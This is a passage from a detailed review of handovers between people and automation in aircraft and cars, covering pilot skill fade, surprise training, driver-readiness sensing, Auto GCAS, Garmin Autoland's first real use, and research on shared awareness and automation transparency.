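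In a second experiment published that year, Casner, Schooler and two colleagues tested whether pilots' skills had faded by having 16 airline pilots fly the same type of simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more when they used automation tended to do worse at these tasks.

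This refines Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use. Moving the controls seems to be a durable skill, perhaps because these pilots had learned it thoroughly before they flew highly automated aircraft. Pilots who have always flown with automation might retain less of that skill. The link with wandering thoughts is only a correlation, since less capable pilots might both lose focus more often and navigate worse. The experiment also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it shows which skills were weak but not how far each had declined.

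Still, the result fits Asiana 214. Comparing height with distance takes simple mental arithmetic, and Bramble said that such skills can fade because precise guidance makes the arithmetic unnecessary. The result fits Air France 447 less well, because the pilot flying also handled the aircraft badly. But neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they had hardly learned this skill in the first place, rather than lost it.

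### Training for surprise

Pilots practise stalls and engine failures in simulators, usually knowing what is coming. In 2013, Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on stalls, wind shear and engine failures on take-off, sometimes in the familiar form used in training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded correctly and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

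In 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested how surprise affects pilots. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. All had practised the recovery beforehand, but they had more difficulty following parts of it when surprised. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain the difference, since the same pilots did both tests with the same training. They had trouble recognising when to use what they knew, or using it under stress.

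These experiments are better evidence about surprise than about startle, which a loud noise can cause even in someone who has been warned. The distinction affects training because a pilot can let a startle pass by holding the aircraft steady for a moment, but surprise lasts until the pilot has found an explanation that fits. In 2018, Landman's group trained ten pilots with unpredictable and varied scenarios and ten others with predictable ones. Those who had the varied training did better in a later surprise test. The experiment was small, and pilots in a simulator always know that something is likely to happen, whereas most flights are uneventful.

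After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that European regulators require regular practice at handling stalls by hand, including at high altitude. After Asiana 214, the NTSB recommended that the airline reinforce the rule that pilots say aloud what they have changed on the autopilot panel, and that it include more manual flying in training and in service. The airline had taught its pilots to use as much automation as possible. The FAA had begun encouraging manual flying in 2013.

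More hand-flying would help with handling and should make pilots more willing to switch off the automation. But pilots who steer by hand along a path the computer has calculated are practising the skill that held up best in Casner's experiment. To keep the other skills, they would also need to work out their own descents and positions, and check the automation's answers against theirs. They could do some of this while the autopilot is flying.

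### Letting the automation adjust itself

Some researchers want adaptive automation, which takes over tasks when the pilot is overloaded and gives some back when the pilot has too little to do. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) reviewed the idea for the US Army in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*. Their search returned 2,555 articles, nearly half of them duplicates, and only 13 met their requirement of applying adaptive automation in aviation. Most of the other articles they examined in full were reviews or proposals.

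Even the 13 are a mixed group. One tested air traffic controllers, another an interface for managing fleets of urban aircraft, and a third a simulated lunar lander. In the lander study, people detected failures more accurately when failures were frequent, whatever the level of automation. Vogl and colleagues recommend exposing pilots to failures in training, returning control to them from time to time during automated flight, and letting them override the automation. They used their own judgement to derive their ten general recommendations from 40 specific ones, so the list is a sensible guide for designers rather than a set of tested results.

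Adaptive automation could keep pilots involved by handing tasks back to them during quiet periods. But each adjustment is a handover, and frequent adjustments give the crew more mode changes to notice. High workload would trigger some of these changes, when pilots are least likely to notice them. On Asiana 214, three pilots missed a single mode change that one of them had caused. Adaptive automation would also have been of little help on Air France 447. The pilots were badly overloaded, but the autopilot had disconnected because it lacked reliable speed readings, and it could not have taken over again until it had them.

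### What applies to drivers

Beliefs about automation probably direct drivers' attention as they do pilots', since the test-track crashes and the BlueCruise investigations suggest the same effect in people with no professional training. Drivers are likely to be more vulnerable than pilots, because many of Asiana's pilots misunderstood the autothrottle despite having manuals, instructors and months of training.

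Unintended changes of control can also happen in cars, where the driver has no colleague whose job is to notice them. In many cars, pressing the accelerator overrides the cruise control's braking, so a driver who rests a foot on the pedal may be preventing the car from slowing down while waiting for it to do so.

Surprise should also affect drivers, though perhaps to a different degree. Pilots can fall back on drilled procedures if they recognise which one applies. Most drivers can only brake or steer, which is easier to remember but may be wrong for the traffic around them. Drivers also have far less time to recover from a bad first reaction. The Air France crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning, five times as long as the driver approaching the cones had.

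Casner's results on fading skills are harder to apply to driving, because most owners of automated cars still drive by hand. The nearest equivalent to a pilot's mental arithmetic is judging whether a van will have passed before the lane ends. Nobody knows whether people who leave that judgement to the car for years will become worse at it.

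## What the automation must know about its limits and about the person

A driver or pilot who takes over needs to know what the automation is doing, and the automation needs information about its own limits and about that person. A car can request a takeover in time only if it detects that it is approaching a limit. To decide how much notice to give, it must also estimate whether the driver is ready. If the driver can't respond at all, the car may have to act in her place.

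### Detecting a limit

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it can handle. Some boundaries are easy to check. A car can compare its position with a map, its speed with a maximum and the rain on the windscreen with a threshold. Other boundaries depend on recognising something on the road. If the software mistakes a row of cones for part of the crash barrier, the car won't detect that it has reached a limit.

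An automated car needs to estimate how uncertain its perception is. Software that identifies objects usually gives each possible label a score, such as 0.9 for "traffic cone". The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects with a score of 0.9 are cones. However, a neural network can give a high score even to an object unlike anything in its training data.

To help a car detect unfamiliar objects, engineers can train several networks separately and compare their answers. The answers tend to match for familiar objects, so a mismatch suggests an unfamiliar one. The car can also check whether its classification of an object stays the same from moment to moment. In Tempe, the Uber test car's classification of Elaine Herzberg kept changing, which was evidence that the car couldn't interpret what it had detected.

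Neither method catches every failure. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so their outputs can match and still be wrong. If a sensor misses an object completely, the software has no detection whose uncertainty it could estimate. This may be why the Mustang in Philadelphia had a confidence level of 0 for the vehicle it was about to hit.

Predicting a failure early is harder than detecting one, because sensors get less information about distant objects. A traffic cone 300 metres away might fill only a few pixels of a camera image. Maps, weather reports and records of where similar cars have needed help can give earlier warning of some problems, but not of a load that has just fallen off a truck. A car that requests help earlier will usually do so on weaker evidence, and more of its requests will be needless.

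### Missed and needless requests

Suppose a fleet of cars drives 100,000 stretches of motorway, and 100 of them contain something the cars can't handle. The software estimates the risk on each stretch, and a car requests a takeover when the estimate passes a threshold. With invented but plausible figures, the choice of threshold might look like this:

| Threshold | Limits caught | Limits missed | Needless requests | Share of requests that were necessary |
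|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 50 | 58% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 500 | 15% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 5,000 | 2% |

Because limits are rare, needless requests soon outnumber necessary ones as the threshold drops. At the medium threshold, the car makes a needless request on only 0.5% of the 99,900 safe stretches, but that is still about 500 requests. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 22.5 needless requests for each additional limit caught, and moving from medium to low adds 500.

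Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless request. If a miss is C times as bad, the car should request a takeover whenever the probability of a limit, p, satisfies:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + C)

If a miss is 100 times as bad, the car should ask at a probability of just 1%.

This rule ignores the effect of false alarms on the driver. Suppose she responds to 95% of requests when most are necessary, but to only 70% when most are unnecessary. She would deal with about 67 of the 100 limits with the high threshold (0.95 × 70) and 63 with the medium threshold (0.70 × 90), so the more sensitive car would be less safe.

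A milder request can ease the trade-off. Asking a driver to watch the road, as Lu did at zebra crossings, demands less of her than asking her to drive, so the car could make that request at a lower probability. The automatic stop that the United Nations regulation requires also helps by protecting a driver who ignores a necessary request. But it makes some false alarms worse, because a driver who ignores a needless request may end up stopped on a motorway.

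### What sensors can register about the driver

Most new cars in Europe already monitor their drivers to some extent. According to Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, European Union rules require a drowsiness warning in every new vehicle from July 2024 and a distraction warning from July 2026. Estimating whether a driver could take over is more ambitious. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, review the kinds of sensor that researchers have tried:

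| Sensor | What it registers | Main weakness before a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Gaze, head angle, facial expression, posture, hands | Can't show what the driver has understood |
| Steering and pedal sensors | Grip, force and movement | Have little to register until the driver takes control |
| Skin and heart sensors | Arousal, stress and fatigue | The same signal can have several causes |
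| Brain sensors | Attention and mental workload | The driver has to wear them |

A model then has to turn these signals into a forecast. Rezaei and Azarmi's model, Driver-Net, uses three cameras that film the driver from the front, from the side and over the shoulder. Software extracts the angle of the head and the positions of the joints and hands from each frame. One part of the model analyzes patterns in these measurements over the last 1.6 seconds, and another analyzes patterns in the video itself. The model combines the results to classify the driver as ready or not ready.

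Rezaei and Azarmi recorded 30 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds and selected 540 clips from each camera. Two experts watched the clips and judged whether the driver was ready about two seconds after a takeover request. The best version of the model agreed with the experts 95.4% of the time in cross-validation, which tests the model on each part of the data after training it on the other parts.

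In a separate test, the model agreed with the experts 43% of the time using head angles alone, and 87% using head, hands and posture together. But Rezaei and Azarmi put equal numbers of ready and not-ready videos into the training set, which by their counts left only about 41 videos of ready drivers among the 398 test videos. A model that always answered "not ready" would have scored 90%. The cross-validation result is more convincing, because the same answer would have been right for only about 60% of the full set.

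The bigger problem is that the experts judged readiness by appearance and didn't ask the drivers what they knew, so the model was trained to recognise people who look ready. It could still help spot a driver who is holding a tablet or facing the back seat.

### Forecasts from the body

The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes a forecast based on how drivers actually took over. Thirty-two people with an average age of 26 played Tetris in a simulator until the automation reached a limit. The researchers recorded their glances, pupils, heart rate and galvanic skin response (the change in how well skin conducts electricity as a person sweats). A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, performed best of the several machine-learning methods they compared.

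The random forest did best with data from the 11 seconds before the takeover. Skin response was the most important predictor, followed by heart rate. The researchers also saw great potential in models that adapt to an individual driver. The foundation's summary doesn't include an accuracy figure or information on whether the researchers tested the model on new drivers, so these findings are more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging whether a car could rely on the forecast.

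A car can film a driver who is reading, but it can't measure her skin unless she is touching or wearing a sensor. A model personalized to one driver needs examples of that driver's own takeovers, and a reliable Level 3 car would produce very few.

In an experiment Azimi and colleagues published in July 2026, the type of hazard mattered much more than what the driver had been doing before the takeover. Thirty-eight drivers each took over six times in a simulator. In half of the takeovers a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, and in the other half a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked the left lane. Before each takeover, the drivers had done nothing, held a conversation or done a spoken memory task.

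Drivers with no other task cleared the pedestrian about 15.1 seconds after their first input and the crash about 8.6 seconds after it. The conversation and the memory task changed these times by less than a second on average, and the differences were not significant. A model that monitors only the driver would therefore leave out the type of hazard, which had the largest influence on how these takeovers went. The car might supply that information if it can identify the hazard, but sometimes it requests a takeover because it can't.

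The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison between hazards. The pedestrian always came before the crash, so drivers may have handled the crash faster partly because they had practised. A pedestrian who stops in the road may also take longer to get past, however aware the driver is.

The body signals were even harder to interpret. Drivers had fewer skin responses when talking or doing the memory task than when they had no task, and they rated the memory task as less demanding than having no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself a strain, or that drivers neglected the tasks to watch the road. The drivers may also have had fewer skin responses just because the periods with a task were shorter, since the number of responses per minute did not differ significantly.

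Azimi and colleagues looked for associations and did not build a forecast, so their experiment has no accuracy figure or test on new drivers. Testing on new drivers matters because clips of the same person look alike, and a model may score well by recognising the person. To find out whether a forecast would work for a new owner of the car, researchers need to exclude all recordings of some drivers from the training data and test the model on those drivers. They need to do the same with whole types of hazard. Rezaei and Azarmi report neither test.

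A model trained only on Tetris players in a simulator may need to be tested again on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72-second average across published experiments. The people in the manufacturers' cars were probably test drivers who were watching the road, but the model could still be badly wrong about them.

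Even good information about awareness may improve a forecast only slightly. In the Delft simulator experiment by Liang and colleagues, awareness measures cut the typical error in predicting the time of the button press by only 0.06 seconds, and some of those measures were ratings that no car would have in advance.

### Where she looks and what she has understood

A gaze recording shows what a driver doesn't know more reliably than what she knows. If a van appeared four seconds ago and she last checked her mirror eight seconds ago, she almost certainly doesn't know about it. A more recent look wouldn't show that she had judged its speed correctly. The car can therefore use gaze to decide what to point out to her, but not to determine whether she is ready to take over.

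The AAA Foundation's researchers tested a simple way to point out hazards that didn't require the car to estimate what the driver had understood. When another car was about to enter the blind spot during a takeover, a red box appeared around the side mirror. Drivers were less likely to collide with a secondary hazard when the box was highly noticeable, flashing five times a second. Only 12 people took part, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

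A driver's actions show more clearly what she has understood. If she signals left while a van is closing in, she has either missed it or misjudged it, but by then the car may have only a second or two to warn her or intervene.

### Fighters that pull themselves up

The automation sometimes takes over from the person. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this on F-16 fighters without estimating the pilot's condition. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and then returns control.

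In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor, in another aircraft, called for a recovery over the radio. With less than four seconds before impact, the system pulled the jet up. The instructor couldn't tell whether the student or the software had done it until they watched the recording after the flight.

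The designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would be useless in combat. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts only at the last instant, and the pilot can override it. A conscious pilot who knew about the ground would already have pulled up by then, so waiting gives the system much of the information it would otherwise need from a sensor on the pilot.

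Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because it is older. Neither count measures how often the system has intervened needlessly in service, though in tests it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

The system also returns control well. A pilot who has just regained consciousness has almost no situational awareness, but gets the aircraft back when it is level or climbing, with time to rebuild that awareness. A driver, by contrast, usually takes over while the car is still heading for the cones.

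### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars can't always wait until the driver has run out of options. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 72 km/h (20 m/s). Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop. A driver who swerves instead, accelerating sideways at 5 m/s², can move two metres across in about 0.9 seconds, while the car travels 18 metres forward.

When the car is 25 metres from the obstacle, its driver may still be planning to steer around it. Braking then may interrupt her. If the car waits until 18 metres to brake, she can no longer swerve in time, but it will hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h. Below roughly 50 km/h this conflict disappears, because stopping takes less distance than swerving.

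Emergency braking still prevents many crashes. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found 46% fewer front-to-rear crashes among equipped cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% fewer among those from 2021–2023. The data covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's January 2025 announcement. The reduction was only 9% for single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The evidence is observational, but the reduction in rear-end crashes is large and greater among newer cars, as one would expect if the braking systems were responsible.

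The US rule that would require stronger emergency braking from September 2029 is now in doubt. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, say that litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration have left carmakers unsure when the rule will take effect and in what form.

### The first emergency Autoland

Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft.

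Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that two pilots had left Aspen, Colorado, without passengers when the cabin suddenly lost pressure at about 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks. The automation engaged, selected an airport near Denver and began announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

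| | What Autoland inferred or chose | What the crew knew or chose, according to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin pressure | Dangerously low | Lost suddenly, for an unknown reason |
| Pilots | Incapacitated | Conscious and wearing oxygen masks |
| Who should land | The automation | The automation, with the pilots ready to take over |

Autoland correctly detected the loss of pressure, but its announcement about the pilots was wrong. Assuming they were incapacitated was reasonable, because people without oxygen at that height can lose the ability to fly within minutes, and a system that waited for proof might have started too late. But it could have announced a loss of pressure and possible incapacitation, which would have been true and more useful to the controllers.

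King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that the pilots could have switched Autoland off. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they left it on because they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming and no explanation for the pressure loss. He also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". Another pilot heard one of them report on the emergency frequency that the aircraft had lost pressure, but the tower treated the aircraft as having no radio. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the Federal Aviation Administration as saying the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

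The aircraft landed safely. The operator, which had an interest in defending its pilots, provided the account of what the crew knew, though the radio call supports the claim that at least one of them was conscious. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, but this was still the only recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success shows that the system can work in an emergency, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

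### Adaptive automation

Autoland takes over only in an emergency, whereas the adaptive automation that researchers have proposed for pilots would move tasks back and forth between the pilot and the system throughout a flight. The trigger may be an event, such as an engine fault; the person's state, such as a high workload; or a drop in the person's performance. In adaptable automation, the person decides when to make the change instead.

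Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies comparing such systems with fixed automation or manual control. The results use the same scale as Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis of partial automation, where 0.5 is a medium effect. Positive numbers mean the systems that change did better.

| Outcome | Average difference | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
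| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others |

Changes triggered by the person's state brought the largest gains, and those triggered by poor performance brought the smallest and least consistent. People sometimes found performance triggers stressful because they worried that the machine would take over whenever they made a mistake. Only two studies tested whether people could still do the task manually afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline.

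As in a cockpit, the main objection is that unrequested changes can make the person lose mode awareness. Johnson reports warnings from some studies that people may fail to take over after an unexpected change because they assume the automation will cope. The averages don't show how serious this problem is, because the safety measure combines awareness scores with responses to failures, and the 35 studies include systems in which people made the changes themselves and so had less reason to be confused.

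Imperfect monitoring would add to the problem. If a car checks the driver's state once a minute and is right 95% of the time, it will be wrong about three times an hour. If each error switches the steering between the driver and the car, she will have to notice three needless changes an hour, and might miss one. Displaying the current mode and the reason for a change should help, and Johnson found that people judged automation better when it was transparent. The car could also ask before it takes a task or gives one back, though an overloaded driver would then also have to answer a question.

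## Shared awareness between people and automation

Over Colorado, Autoland correctly detected the loss of cabin pressure, but only the pilots knew that they were conscious. A person and an automated system often have different information about a situation, and the differences matter most when one hands over to the other. Team researchers have three accounts of how this information should fit together, and each implies a different approach to designing what gets handed over.

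### Team, shared and distributed awareness

In 1995, Endsley defined team awareness as the degree to which each team member has the awareness their responsibilities require. If two people need a fact and only one has it, the team's awareness is deficient. Shared awareness covers only what both people need to know, and it is high when both have the same correct understanding of it. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses both definitions and calls for research on applying them to people who work with AI.

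Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed distributed awareness as an alternative. Their paper *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* gives the example of a fire crew with a gas analyser. The analyser shows that a toxic gas has passed a threshold, so the firefighter carrying it decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway and orders the crew back to their vehicles, without ever reading the meter. On this account, the knowledge belongs to the whole system, and its parts can hold different pieces as long as the pieces are compatible and reach whoever needs them. It also helps if each part has a record of who holds what.

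Stanton and colleagues argue that trying to share everything can do harm, because extra communication takes time, brings in irrelevant information and can put too much emphasis on the wrong exchanges. This is a proposal rather than a finding, but it seems plausible for a driver who has nine seconds to act.

The three accounts lead to different designs for the closed lane:

| Account | What a good handover achieves | What the car should pass on |
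|---|---|---|
| Team awareness | The driver knows everything that driving now requires | The closure, the van, her speed and the fact that she will be in control |
| Shared awareness | The driver's picture and the car's data match, and are right, on whatever both need | Who is in control, which lane is closed and when the car will reach the cones |
| Distributed awareness | Each piece reaches whoever needs it in time | Only what the driver lacks, such as the van, and where to find the rest |

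Distributed awareness describes the journey before the request well, since the car can keep track of the van while the driver reads. At the handover, the car stops driving, so the driver needs to know where the van is herself or needs the car to keep supplying that information, as a blind-spot warning does. Team awareness is the better checklist at this point because her role has changed, and she now needs to know a great deal about the road instead of almost nothing. Shared awareness gives the shortest list, but that list includes who is steering, and a mismatch about this could leave nobody steering.

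### Scoring a pair

On any one item, a pair can be in one of four states: both right, only one right, both wrong in the same way, or both wrong in different ways. In the invented example below, researchers freeze a simulation just after the takeover request, question the driver and compare her answers with the car's data.

| Item | Truth | Car's data | Driver's answer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
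| Which lane is closed ahead? | The car's own lane | The car's own lane | The car's own lane | Both right |
| Is the next lane free now? | No, a van is approaching | No | Yes | Only the car right |
| What is beside the first cone? | A road worker | Another cone | A road worker | Only the driver right |
| Does the next lane stay open past the cones? | No, it closes 200 metres later | Yes | Yes | Both wrong alike |
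| What is the temporary speed limit? | 60 km/h | 120 km/h | 80 km/h | Both wrong differently |

The car and driver agree on two items out of five (40%), but they have shared awareness of only one (20%). Some researchers would also count the fourth item, as inaccurate shared awareness. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) argue in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* that awareness is shared only if it is also accurate, which is the more useful rule for preventing crashes.

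Now suppose the car displays all its data and the driver believes everything she reads. Agreement rises to 100%, and shared awareness doubles to 40%. But she is still right about only two items, because she has learned about the van but now mistakes the road worker for a cone. If she and the car could correct each other's mistakes, both would be right about three items. A simple score also weights the five items equally, although mistaking a worker for a cone could kill someone.

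The driver and the car disagreed on three of the items at the start, which gave one of them a reason to check. They agreed on a wrong answer to the fourth, so neither had a reason to check it. The driver may even have got her answer from the car's map, in which case the map's error explains both answers.

A shared picture of a situation can mislead a team, as Taylor, Endsley and Henderson showed in an exercise they ran in 1996. Teams had to find a series of objects, carry out a simulated bombing mission and reach a meeting point on time. Some first watched a video that walked them through the mission, but the researchers had set traps that departed from the instructions. The teams that had seen the video did very well while events went as expected and were far more likely than the others to fall into the traps. The most effective teams kept checking whether everyone had the same picture and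 questioned their assumptions.

### Passing on the picture

People in a team can build shared awareness by talking, looking at the same displays or being in the same place. Two pilots, for example, both feel the aircraft vibrate and hear the engines change pitch. A driver and an automated car are on the same road but sense it differently, and the National Academies point out that people and AI systems also interpret what they sense in different ways. These differences make mismatches in their awareness likely.

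More communication doesn't necessarily mean more shared awareness. Mosier and Chidester found in 1991 that better aircrews communicated less often than worse ones, probably because they understood the task in the same way and drew the same conclusions without discussing them. But Sorensen's doctoral thesis found that more effective teams communicated a great deal, in a different pattern from less effective ones. In a military rescue exercise with 17 people, Saner and colleagues found that pairs further from the central coordinating team shared more awareness than closer pairs, the opposite of what they had expected. A driver who barely knows how her car's software interprets a row of cones can't draw the conclusions an experienced co-pilot would, so the car has to display more of those conclusions.

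In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory set out what automation should display to be transparent. Their model has three levels, which match the three levels of situational awareness. For the closed lane, the car might show:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing | Holding the lane at 120 km/h and requesting a takeover |
| 2 | Why | The lane closes in 300 metres, and the system can't handle the closure |
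| 3 | What it expects, and how certain the forecast is | The van will probably draw level in seven seconds |

Transparency in this sense concerns the present and the near future. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, distinguishes it from explanation, which is mostly about why a system did something in the past and helps people understand how it works. For example, a driver might want to know why her car asked her to take over on an empty road, but that explanation can wait until she has parked.

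Mercado and colleagues tested Chen's model in 2016. People managed a group of uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended plans, some of them wrong. According to the National Academies, adding the reasons for a recommendation increased correct use of the software's advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct use by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. People also trusted the software more, and their perceived workload didn't rise.

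The 14% is the most encouraging of these results because rejecting bad advice is one way to cope with a failure. But choosing between plans is different from taking over control, and people can compare plans they had no part in making. Other experiments on Chen's model found that adding predictions improved awareness, performance and trust.

Kunze and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test to a car handover, using automation that displayed how uncertain it was. People took over better and trusted the system more, but the display also increased their workload. Such information may be worth some extra work while the driver has time to spare, but much less so once she has to steer.

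Information also has to pass from the person to the automation. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* discusses the work of Michael Barnes and colleagues, who want both sides to be able to give and request information. A driver can signal left to show where she means to go, but most cars can detect that she hasn't understood a warning only from what she does next.

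### Offer, acceptance and confirmation

A driver may understand the road and still be unsure whether she or the car is steering. Pilots avoid this uncertainty by saying aloud who has control. US flight instructors teach a three-step exchange. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls." The other pilot takes the controls and replies, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats, "You have the flight controls," and lets go.

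The reply shows that the second pilot has accepted the task, and the repetition shows that the first pilot heard the reply. If no reply comes, the first pilot keeps flying. As long as both follow the routine, one of them always has control and both know which one. On Asiana 214, by contrast, control of speed passed from the autothrottle to a pilot without such an exchange, and only a word on a display indicated the change.

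An interface can have the same three steps. The takeover request is the offer. The driver accepts with an action she is unlikely to perform by accident, such as gripping the wheel and pressing a button. The car then confirms with a clear message that she is driving before it stops steering. A required step may also prompt drivers to put their phones away first, as saying "Ready to drive" may have done in the UK user-in-charge study.

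The comparison with pilots doesn't hold if the driver doesn't reply. A pilot can usually keep flying until the other is ready, but a car nearing a closed lane can't wait indefinitely and needs a safe default such as stopping. Requiring a button press can also interfere when the driver swerves to avoid a danger, so the car should let her override it at once and confirm afterwards who has control.

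Accepting control doesn't prove that a driver is aware of the situation, since she can press a button without having seen a nearby van. Air traffic controllers partly solve a similar problem by having pilots repeat important instructions and listening for mistakes. Before a planned motorway exit, a car could ask the driver to check her mirror and use its camera to confirm that she looked. If only nine seconds were left for the handover, this check would probably take more time than it was worth.

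In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks and could automate some of the tasks. In half the sessions it suggested the change and the pilot decided, and in the other half it made the change itself.

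The pilots understood the situation much better when they could choose whether to accept each offer. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking tasks it was handling. The effect on comprehension was large, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 would mean that the method of handover explained all the variation. Making these choices may have distracted the pilots, but the benefit outweighed any distraction.

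In this experiment, the automation offered to take over a task, so the results don't show that a driver would benefit in the same way from being asked to take one back. A pilot who accepts help is already following the task, unlike a driver who has been reading. The desktop tasks were also much simpler than flying.

### Whether transparency is a free lunch

Automating less can reduce the harm of automation failures, but it also gives up some of the benefit in routine work. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) suggests that transparency could be a "free lunch" because it reduces the harm of failures while keeping the benefit.

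How much a display can help depends on why people fail to understand what is going on. Wickens gives two reasons: they no longer make the decisions themselves, and they can't see what the automation is doing. A display can directly fix only the second. If passive processing causes most of the problem, as Endsley and Kiris concluded from their navigation experiment, even an excellent display would restore only part of the lost awareness.

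Wickens supports the claim with two experiments led by Fitri Trapsilawati. The 48 participants had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended one that would have put an aircraft in conflict with a third aircraft. Half the participants had an extra display showing the traffic from the side, so they could see the aircraft's relative heights. Those with the display coped much better with the first failure than the others did, and slightly better with routine work. They also scored higher on SAGAT.

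The side view did not explain the aid's reasoning, although it appeared to help without any drawback. Wickens's definition of transparency is broad enough to include a clear view of the raw data that the automation is processing. Controllers with no aid would probably have benefited from the same view. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing people the traffic than for showing them how the automation works.

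The result is also imprecise, because each person can have only one first failure. With at most 24 people in a group, a single person changes the group's success rate by at least four percentage points. The extra display also raised SAGAT scores more when the aid was fully reliable than when it could fail, which does not fit well with the view that better awareness explains the better recovery.

Reviews of the wider evidence on transparency differ. In 2022, Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and, according to the National Academies, found significant support for the idea that transparency counters the effects of being out of the loop. Other reviews, including van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024) and Sargent, Walters and Wickens's *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation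 Transparency* (2023), link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. But Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, in a meta-analysis of ten studies, could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

An inconclusive average is not evidence that transparency does nothing. The studies made different things transparent in different tasks, so a real benefit in some of them could disappear in the average. Experiments from 2025 suggest where the benefit might be:

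- In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), extra information improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision.
- In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), people with better control of their attention used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent. People with poorer control did not.
- In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), more transparency improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. Giving people feedback intended to correct their trust added nothing.

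The second result is the most troubling for carmakers because they can't select drivers who are good at controlling their attention, as an air force can with its operators. A driver who has just put down a book may also control her attention less well than usual.

Vogl and colleagues ran an experiment in which, for half of the sessions, the display showed what the automation was doing and why. This raised the pilots' workload and worsened their monitoring, comprehension and projection, although the researchers had expected it to reduce workload and improve awareness. Transparency on its own didn't significantly increase trust either. The best combination was the plainer display with a choice about each change, and the worst was the transparent display with forced changes.

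A likely reason is that the transparent display gave participants more to read while they did four tasks. That would also explain the contrast with Mercado's experiment, in which information about a plan was part of the decision people had to make. Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with more detail in selected phases or when the pilot asks for it. They didn't test how pilots recovered from a failure, so their result suggests that transparency has drawbacks but doesn't show whether it helps when automation fails.

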